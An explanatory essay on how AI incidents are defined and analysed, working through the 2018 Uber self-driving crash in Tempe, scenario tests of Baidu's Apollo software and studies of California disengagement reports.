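# Analysing AI Incidents: Technical Failure, Context and Accountability

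## What counts as an AI incident and the three questions asked about it

AI incident analysis is the study of events in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Its practitioners include crash investigators, regulators, company engineers, lawyers and the editors of public databases. They borrow much of their method from aviation, rail and other industries with a longer record of accidents. An *AI incident*, in the plainest sense, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could plausibly have become an incident but harmed nobody.

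In an invented case, a grocery chain runs delivery robots, built by another firm, on the pavements of a hilly town. On a wet evening, one robot leaves the kerb to cross a cycle lane and hits a cyclist coming down the hill, who falls and breaks her wrist. The robot's log shows that its software detected her four seconds before the collision and predicted that she would arrive one second after the robot had cleared the lane. A remote employee of the chain had the robot's camera feed on one of six screens but was looking at another. Until the previous month, each employee had watched three screens.

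The three questions about an AI incident are what failed in the system, what circumstances surrounded the failure, and who is accountable for it. The builder's engineers would start with the first question and want the log. The chain's safety staff would start with the second and want the staffing records, and the cyclist's lawyer would start with the third and want the contract between the chain and the builder.

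### Function, context and accountability

Engineers commonly separate four functions in a machine that moves by itself. *Perception* detects, classifies and tracks the people and objects around the machine. *Prediction* estimates what they will do next. *Planning* chooses the machine's course, and *actuation* carries out that choice, for instance by braking or steering.

The robot in the example failed at prediction. Its software located the cyclist but did not account for the hill when forecasting her speed. Other failures could have caused the same broken wrist. If rain on the lens had hidden her, perception would have failed. If the forecast had been right but the robot had crossed anyway because its designers had set too high a penalty on late deliveries, planning would have failed. If the software had ordered a stop but worn brakes had let the robot roll into the lane, actuation would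 have failed.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as browsers or code, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a similar list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their example is a coding assistant that has to add the payment service Stripe to a web application. The assistant may overlook existing code and plan a duplicate of it (observation), or miss that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding). It may build its own form for card details when Stripe's ready-made elements carry less security risk (decision-making), or leave out error handling as it writes the code (action execution). These labels describe visible flaws in what the agent does, and Ezell and colleagues note that they do not imply a human-like mind.

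*Context* is whatever surrounded the failure and made it more likely or worse. It includes the environment, here the hill, the rain and the fading light, and the task, which sent the robot across a cycle lane under a delivery deadline. It also includes human intervention, or the lack of it, and the organisation: how the chain staffed its control room, which routes it approved and what testing it asked the builder for. Organisational factors are the easiest to miss because no camera records them, so somebody has to ask who raised the number of screens from three to six, and why.

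*Accountability* is the duty of a person or company to explain an event and bear its consequences. Where a court or regulator can enforce that duty, it becomes *liability*. Corporate accountability covers steps a company takes on its own or under pressure from its owners and customers, such as publishing an account of the event, withdrawing a product or dismissing a manager. Civil accountability comes through lawsuits, such as a claim by the cyclist for compensation. Criminal accountability begins when a prosecutor charges a person or company with an offence, and regulatory accountability begins when an agency orders a recall, imposes a fine or withdraws a permit. One broken wrist can lead to several of these, with different outcomes. For example, the chain might settle with the cyclist within weeks and lose its permit a year later.

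### Incidents and near misses

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that public databases mostly adopt one of two definitions of an AI incident. If the cyclist swerves and rides on unhurt, the two definitions give different answers about whether an incident has occurred.

One definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated in it. The other comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires that the system's development, use or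 malfunction has led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an *AI hazard* and includes near misses in that category. The swerve is therefore an incident for the database and a hazard for the OECD.

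The definitions also differ over the word "alleged". Atherton and McGregor's archive holds publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not rule on every claim. The OECD's definition sounds stricter, but Ezell and colleagues note that the OECD's incident monitor, like the database, draws its cases from news articles. The stricter definition therefore does not by itself make the facts better established.

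The database also excludes some close calls. Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, they count a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The swerving cyclist was clearly outside the system, but a remote employee who presses the stop button is harder to classify. She intervened, as the worker did, but Atherton and McGregor also allow human operators to be part of an AI system, and stopping the robot is her job at the chain. An editor could argue for either classification. This ambiguity is a problem because the number of times a supervisor had to step in is some of the best evidence of how well a machine works on its own.

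The OECD's category of hazard is much broader. Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a forecast that ignores hills is a hazard before any robot leaves the depot. The AI Incident Database records these separately as "issues". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues planned to align these issues with the OECD's hazards. Even if the two matched exactly, near misses that the database lists as incidents would still be hazards under the OECD's definition. Incident 8, for instance, concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which Paeth and colleagues describe as behaviour that would have caused harm but for other factors in the environment.

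Whether near misses count as incidents affects how many cases there are to analyse. In an early set of labels in the AI Incident Database, labellers marked 41 of 100 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Excluding near misses would therefore remove over a quarter of the 56 cases they could classify. This is a loose estimate because so many cases were unclear and the sample was small, early and limited to cases that the press had noticed.

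Leaving out near misses would also affect the three questions unevenly. What went wrong with the forecast, and why one employee was watching six screens, don't depend on whether the cyclist swerved in time, so an engineer or a safety specialist can learn as much from the near miss as from the case where the cyclist breaks a wrist. The lawyer has far less to work with in a near miss, because nobody has an injury to claim for. A collection that includes only events that caused harm will therefore lean towards those that somebody has to answer for, and whether an event is included will depend partly on luck.

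Sidhu and colleagues observe that a wider duty to report may burden both the companies that file reports and the authorities that read them, and they list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. An organisation can also study near misses without defining them as incidents. Under NASA's (2000) mishap procedures, close calls are not mishaps, but investigators must still examine them so that the agency can fix the cause before a repetition does serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise treats the level at which a risk has materialised as one of seven separate choices in building a reporting system, alongside others such as enforcement and the anonymity of reporters. On that approach, the definition of "incident" matters less than which events someone has a duty to investigate. Few AI events carry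 such a duty. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and laws that require reports, each with its own thresholds and deadlines, mostly cover harm that has already happened.

Neither definition specifies where one incident ends and the next begins. If five robots misjudge five cyclists on the same hill, the editors of the database may treat the later collisions as *variants*, meaning distinct events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Slow harms are even harder to divide into incidents. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Where the boundaries are drawn affects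 what investigators examine. They may search a few seconds of log after a single collision, but look at the institution itself when it has let wrongful accusations continue for years.

### Proximate cause, contributing factor, responsible party

Everyday talk about blame runs together three things that analysts keep apart. A *proximate cause* is the event or condition immediately before the harm that directly produced it, and without which the harm would not have happened. In the example it is the robot's entry into the lane on a wrong forecast. (American lawyers use the same phrase for a cause closely enough tied to the harm for a court to attach liability, which is a different idea.)

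The "without which" clause is a *counterfactual test*, which asks whether the harm would still have happened if one element were removed. Atherton and McGregor apply the test to the AI system as a whole when they decide whether a case belongs in the database. They ask whether the particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. Investigators of a single accident apply the test to one element at a time.

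The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020), which sets the structure of rail accident reports, defines a *causal factor* as anything whose correction or avoidance would, in all likelihood, have prevented the event. A *contributing factor* made the event likelier, brought it on sooner or worsened its consequences, but removing it would not have prevented the event. A sharp edge on the robot's lid that cut the cyclist's arm as she fell is a contributing factor, because she would have fallen without it. The six screens are harder to classify. The staffing was causal if an employee with three screens would almost certainly have stopped the robot, and contributing if the employee only might have. The logs can't settle this because they only record what happened with six screens.

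The Commission also uses the term *systemic factor* for a causal or contributing factor of an organisational, managerial, societal or regulatory kind that is likely to affect similar events in future. Doubling the screens is a systemic factor whether it was causal or contributing.

Writers on AI usually use "contributing factor" more loosely. Ezell and colleagues, for example, apply it to every kind of cause in their framework, including some that would pass the Commission's test for a causal factor. In this broader and more common sense, a contributing factor is any condition that helped bring about the harm or made it worse without being its direct cause.

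Investigations need to go beyond the proximate cause because the underlying causes otherwise go on producing similar mishaps. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, says investigators often identify the part or person that failed, name the immediate cause and stop there. If the robot's builder only corrected the forecast for hills, an employee with six screens would later miss something else.

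A *responsible party* is a person or organisation that has to answer for the event, and causal analysis alone does not identify one. The hill helped to cause the collision but cannot be a responsible party. The builder's forecast was the proximate cause, yet the chain may have to answer for the collision because it chose the route and the staffing. The early labels in the AI Incident Database assigned responsibility to whoever had operational control over the system, or control over those who did, which would mean the chain and not the builder. Atherton and McGregor now record the developer and the deployer separately. They also warn that calling a system implicated does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect. The European Union makes the same distinction in its rules on air accidents, which define "causes" with the proviso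 that identifying them does not imply assigning fault.

### Other ways to divide an incident

The division into function, context and accountability is an analyst's convention. Other writers divide incidents differently, and none of their schemes is an agreed standard. Ezell and colleagues also use three categories, but theirs are system factors (training, design and other things that stay the same between uses), contextual factors (the task, tools and information in a particular use) and cognitive errors. They place cognitive errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the other two. Accountability is not one of their categories. They acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur. For example, an agent's reward function, the signal that its training optimises, is part of the system but also encodes a goal set by the task. In such cases, they advise using whichever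 category best helps to find a remedy.

Sidhu and colleagues describe analysing a single incident as a search for technical, organisational and contextual factors. This splits what this convention calls context in two and again leaves responsibility to others. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors may find it useful to distinguish misuse, failure and security. Misuse exposes a gap in the question of what failed, because a scammer can clone a voice with a tool that works exactly as its makers intended. No function failed in that case, so the analysis has to rely on context and accountability alone.

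Analysts who accept some version of the three questions still disagree about which to ask first. This disagreement shows in the inquiries that followed a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Some would first find the function that failed, because engineers can repair and test a specific fault. Others, many of them from systems safety, which explains accidents by weak controls across an organisation and its technology, would first explain the surrounding conditions that let the fault through. A third group would first establish who is responsible, because companies have little reason to change until somebody is held accountable. Still others would wait until people record incidents in a common form, because a single case cannot show which failures recur.

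## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, examined in all three ways

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat and was unhurt.

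The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case and set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data, so they could follow the last six seconds before the crash in steps of a second or less.

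### What failed in the system

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When these detected an object, the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", for unknown objects. A label usually came with a *goal*, an assumption about where such an object is heading. For example, the software normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The software combined the goal with the object's *tracking history*, the positions it had already recorded, to forecast a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's course or slowed it down.

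The table shows how this process handled Herzberg. The times and labels come from the NTSB, which did not sort the steps by function and in one passage counts path prediction as part of perception.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Perception: radar detects her, with the wrong label |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Perception: lidar detects her as an unknown object |
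| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Perception and prediction: new label, no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Prediction: software gives her the goal of a car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Still, or along the left lane | Perception and prediction: history lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Perception and prediction: new label, no history |
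| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Prediction: software gives her the goal of a cyclist |
| 1.5 | Other | Still, partly in the car's lane | Planning: software plots a course round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Planning: software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Planning: wait ends, alarm sounds, software plans a gentle slowdown |

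Perception half worked. The sensors logged no faults and found Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software never once labelled her a pedestrian. (The prose of the *Vehicle Automation Report* has "other" as the first label. Its own timeline and the main report both have "vehicle".)

Prediction did worse because of how Uber had designed it. Each time the label changed, the software dropped the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. Anyone watching for a second or two would have seen her walking across the road from left to right, but the software kept starting again from a single position and could only treat her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a second reading, the software used the typical motion of that class and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car.

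The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have forecast a crossing from her observed speed if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, but the wrong labels prevented that. Keeping the history of her positions might have been enough by itself, since they showed her moving across the road regardless of the label.

The software planned a way round the pedestrian only 1.5 seconds before impact, when it took her to be a stationary object. Three-tenths of a second later it placed her fully in the car's path, and steering round her was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator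 time to take over. Uber had added this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not tell the operator that the delay had begun.

After the wait, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Herzberg's was the second case, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

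The braking limits probably mattered more than the wait, though the wait looks like the worst design choice. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, braking at once within the limits would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph. The Volvo could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g on that road according to Tempe police. Given the limits, the collision would have happened even without the wait, but it would have been somewhat less severe. The more important errors came in the 4.4 seconds before the wait, when the software had detected Herzberg but predicted that she would stay out of the way.

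Nothing suggests that actuation failed. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. A slight communication delay left them unsure whether the slowdown had started by the time Vasquez grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact, but by then a slowdown would have made no difference.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept the tracking history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. It told the NTSB that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing and began to brake more than four seconds before that time. This fits the diagnosis, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not isolate the effect of any single repair.

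### What surrounded the failure

The road was dark, but not as dark as it looked on video. In the footage from the car's cameras, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found considerably better visibility than the video showed, with working street lights nearby. Four nights after the crash, Tempe police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet. That distance is a maximum, because the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

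Herzberg was crossing where Arizona law did not allow it, 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk. The median beside the crash site had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, but also signs telling people not to cross there. The city has since replaced the bricks with rocks. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood. The NTSB judged that the level strongly indicated impairment, but said only that drugs had "possibly" affected her decision to cross.

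The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. The real car might therefore have done less well, although Thatcham Research, a British testing body, restaged the crash on a closed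 course with a dummy and found that the standard Volvo either missed it or slowed down significantly.

Uber relied on the operator instead. Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it, which covers almost the whole period in which the software was mislabelling Herzberg. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators made notes about the system's behaviour, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

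Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to make those notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that the tablet had made note-taking easier and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. The NTSB judged that Uber had removed a safeguard, since a colleague could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to look up. It also pointed to *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had already completed this route 73 times in automated mode.

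Uber's managers could check for phone use by reviewing the inward-facing video, but supervisors said they rarely did so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Catching so many with so few reviews should have prompted regular checks on all the other operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a video of Vasquez, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

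Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, although it employed more than 1,000 people. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered the safety manager's job. The unit's operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. One part of the company was therefore preparing staff for a situation that the software could not handle. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

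Arizona did not check any of this either. It did not require companies to apply for permission before testing an automated car with a person inside, and Uber submitted nothing.

### Who had to answer for it

When the NTSB closes an investigation, it issues a *probable cause*, its formal finding of why an accident happened, together with contributing factors. For Tempe it named "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Whether an operator in her position is better described as a cause or as one of the conditions is a matter of dispute. The contributing factors, in the NTSB's order, were:

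1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
3. Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
5. the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB attributed the three factors concerning Uber to a poor safety culture. The software's errors are not on the list, but they appear in the separate findings, where the NTSB criticises Uber for not managing the risk that its system would fail to classify a person crossing mid-block and predict their path. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, and no litigant can use its report in a suit for damages, so lawyers and prosecutors had to reach their own conclusions.

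The first consequence for Uber was regulatory. On 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend the company's permission to test there. Uber had already stopped testing on public roads everywhere, and in May it closed its Tempe operation.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband, reaching an agreement by 29 March, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018). Neither side disclosed the terms, so the public never learned what Uber paid or whether it admitted anything.

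The decision on criminal charges took longer. The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part in a letter of 4 March 2019, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She thought the collision video probably misrepresented events and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her finding on Uber removed the conflict of interest, and the case went back to Maricopa County.

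Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

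The two sides were still arguing about her phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB's investigators that her own phone was in her purse and the company phone was on the passenger seat. The camera could not see the bottom of the console. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these versions, but the difference matters because an operator reading a work message is partly doing what her employer has set up for her. Her lawyer also argued that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

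Of everyone on the NTSB's list, then, only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

### What each analysis would have recommended

An engineer working from the timeline would have told Uber to keep the tracking history when a label changes, allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and remove the one-second wait. Uber had done all three by the time it returned to public roads on 20 December 2018. It also let the software brake to soften an unavoidable crash and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Within nine months of the crash, engineers had also solved the problem that had justified switching off Volvo's warning and emergency braking. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so Volvo's systems now stayed on.

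The NTSB notes that Uber had planned some of these repairs before the crash, so the investigation did not prompt all of them. Uber also said that false alarms had not increased without the wait, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Those tests are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a city road at 45 mph.

Uber also acted on the problems a safety specialist would have started with, which were the empty second seat, the unwatched video and the missing safety department. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera that chimes and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It made its staff sign the phone policy as a separate document, and it hired experienced managers to run a safety department independent of the developers. The NTSB's one formal recommendation to Uber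 was to finish building a *safety management system*, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, which Uber expected to complete by 2024. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving unit, so the closure does not by itself prove that anyone completed the work.

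Someone mainly interested in accountability would have asked for duties that bind a company before anybody is hurt. The NTSB's other five recommendations partly meet this aim. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate the submissions. It asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge every state to do the same.

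These recommendations fared worse than the repairs that Uber could make alone. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules for cars with a person inside, and any other developer could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania acted sooner, although no recommendation was addressed to it. In July 2018 it published guidance asking for a second operator or extra training above 25 mph, and its officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. The guidance is voluntary, but all six developers then testing in the state had applied for a permit.

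Only 16 developers had filed a self-assessment with the federal government by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB was still asking NHTSA to require and evaluate safety information about systems under test in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to a federal consultation on safety rules for automated driving.

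## The view that analysis should find the function that failed

Engineers who put the technical question first think an inquiry should start by finding the fault, because they need to know what failed before they can repair it. When a car hits a pedestrian, the cause may be a detector that loses people beside parked vans or a planner that edges forward while someone is still in the road, and fixing one does not fix the other. If the inquiry leads only to better supervision and stricter rules, the same faulty code still runs in every car in the fleet.

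The second argument for this view is that machines keep records that people do not. A driver who has hit someone can offer only her memory of what she saw. An automated car can store what its sensors measured, which objects its software detected, where it predicted they would go and what commands it sent to the brakes. The second-by-second account of the Tempe crash came from such data. After the inquiry, engineers can also test every later version of the software against the recording before release.

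### From log to fault

The method has four steps:

1. Align the logs in time. Cameras, lidar and software modules record at different rates and sometimes by different clocks. At 15 metres per second, an error of a tenth of a second misplaces the car by 1.5 metres.
2. Check each function's output against its input. A planner that drives into a space because perception reported it empty has done its own job correctly.
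3. Mark the first wrong output, since later errors often follow from it.
4. Replay the event with that output corrected and everything else unchanged. This is the counterfactual test, applied to a single function. If the harm disappears, the analyst has found a fault that mattered. If the harm remains, she goes back to the logs.

Someone also has to decide what counts as wrong. This is fairly easy for perception, because a person can look at the raw images and mark where the pedestrian was. Planning is harder to judge because two competent drivers may choose differently in the same situation. The analyst therefore needs a written requirement to check against, such as a minimum gap.

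Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 40 m ahead. The car needs 0.5 s to react once it has detected her, and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking. If it detects her immediately, it stops after 26.25 m, which is 13.75 m short of her.

Now suppose perception detects her one second late. The car travels 15 m in that second, so 25 m remain. It covers another 7.5 m while reacting, which leaves 17.5 m for a stop that needs 18.75 m. The car hits her at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 17.5) = √15, or about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

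In the log of this collision, the lidar data include the pedestrian from the moment she steps out, but the list of detected objects omits her for a second. That omission is the first wrong output. The planner ordered braking on time once she was on the list, and the brakes delivered their 6 m/s². When the analyst replays the event with the detection inserted at 40 m, the car stops with 13.75 m to spare, which confirms the diagnosis. At 15 m/s the car covers that distance in about 0.92 s, so a detector that was half a second late would have had the same kind of defect without causing a collision.

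The replay alone would not have identified perception as the fault, though. Even with the detection a second late, the car would have stopped in time if it had reacted in 0.4 s, braked at 6.5 m/s² or approached at 14.5 m/s, so each of these changes also passes the counterfactual test. Perception is "the" fault only because the reaction time, braking and speed met their specifications, which somebody chose. An engineer can accept this and still say that the late detection is the right thing to repair, but cannot establish that from the log alone.

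Another weakness of replays is that a recorded pedestrian follows the same path whatever the car does, whereas a real one might have stopped or run when the car braked. Replays therefore become less informative the further the corrected car departs from the original drive. Changing only one thing is also difficult in practice, which is why Uber's rerun of the Tempe data fell short of the fourth step.

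### Tests of the Apollo software

Engineers can stage the same event repeatedly on a test track, which crash investigators cannot do. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping and how long she stopped.

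The team first ran 1,294 versions of the scenario in a simulator containing a detailed copy of the track. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. That margin is narrow, because the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre. About 2 per cent of the simulated runs were unsafe. The team then picked seven cases to stage on the real track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo 3.5 and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. About eight people took half a day to set up and another half-day to do some 25 runs.

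Of 23 recorded runs, six were unsafe. Five of those came from the eight runs of the two cases that had failed in simulation, and one came from the other fifteen. The team then replayed the data in Dreamview, a tool that displays what Apollo's perception, prediction and planning were doing at each moment, and assigned each unsafe run to a function:

- Perception accounted for one run, the only collision. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first, then crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and hit it.
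- Prediction accounted for one run. Apollo forecast that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so moving forward looked safe.
- Planning accounted for four runs, in which Apollo switched back and forth between giving way and going first.

The replay distinguished between failures that would have looked much the same to an observer on the pavement, who would have seen a car edging towards somebody in the road. Retraining the detector in response to the collision would have left the most common fault in place.

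But the evidence does not fully support such a neat sorting. Fremont and colleagues rightly call these "hypothesized causes", because they watched the replays but did not rerun them with the suspect output corrected. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often Apollo 3.5 fails at planning, and that version was already old when they published.

One case produced a prediction failure, two planning failures and a safe run, all from the same settings. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to trigger the dummy by hand, and some came from the software. The team fed the conditions of four track runs back into the simulator, five times each, and the car's path differed every time even though the simulator is deterministic. A single replay in which the corrected car stops could therefore be luck. An analyst would need to run the original and corrected versions many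 times and compare how often each one hits the pedestrian.

### Disengagements in California

Crashes are rare, so engineers also look for faults by studying *disengagements*, when the software hands control back to the person in the driver's seat or that person takes it. California has long required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. Most hurt nobody, but the reports contain thousands of descriptions of what went wrong.

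Banerjee, Jha and colleagues made an early attempt to sort disengagements by cause in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). Their data covered 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars from 12 manufacturers, over 1,116,605 miles driven between September 2014 and November 2016. The companies had filed scanned documents in different formats, so the team converted these to text and built a dictionary of phrases characteristic of each fault tag. A program then gave each disengagement the tag that shared the most phrases with its entry. For example, a Nissan entry saying that the car "didn't see the lead vehicle" was tagged as a recognition fault. The team grouped the tags into faults of machine learning and faults of the computer system, such as crashed software or a broken sensor.

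The study attributed 64 per cent of disengagements to machine learning, with about 44 per cent in perception and 20 per cent in planning and control, and roughly a third to the computer system. These shares have often been cited to support the claim that perception is the weak part of automated driving, but two features of the study make them less reliable.

First, the team counted external surprises such as roadworks, cyclists and bad weather as perception problems, so a Waymo entry blaming "a recklessly behaving road user" went into the machine-learning group. That is defensible, since a good driver copes with reckless people, but it inflates the share attributed to perception with events in which the detector may have worked perfectly.

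The second is coverage. The breakdown by manufacturer includes only Delphi, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Waymo, and the team set Tesla aside because almost all its entries were unclassifiable. The other four filed a total of 1,431 disengagements. Weighting their figures by the number of reports gives 64 per cent for machine learning, the same as the headline figure. The headline figure therefore probably rests on about a quarter of the 5,328 disengagements and excludes the 3,427 from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch.

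Later studies of the California reports found proportions that differ from these and from one another. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), the US Department of Transportation attributed 17 per cent of disengagements to perception and 21 per cent to planning. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, attributed 10 per cent of about 39,000 disengagements to perception and 17 per cent to planning. The fall from 44 to 10 per cent does not show that perception improved. The largest class in the 2025 study, at 39 per cent, is "operator takeover", which appears to record who ended the automated driving, not what had gone wrong, and could include many perception failures.

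*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling* (Baş Kaman and Yücel, 2025) covers 17,406 disengagements reported from 2021 to 2023, of which drivers started 14,936 and the software 2,470. Text analysis attributed 1,321 of the disengagements that the software started mainly to hardware and only 63 mainly to perception. This makes sense, because a computer can detect a lost connection, but a detector that misses a cyclist produces no error. The failures most likely to injure someone are therefore mainly among those that drivers started, where the evidence is often a short phrase the company wrote afterwards. More than half of all the reports came from Apple, so any pooled percentage mostly describes Apple's test cars.

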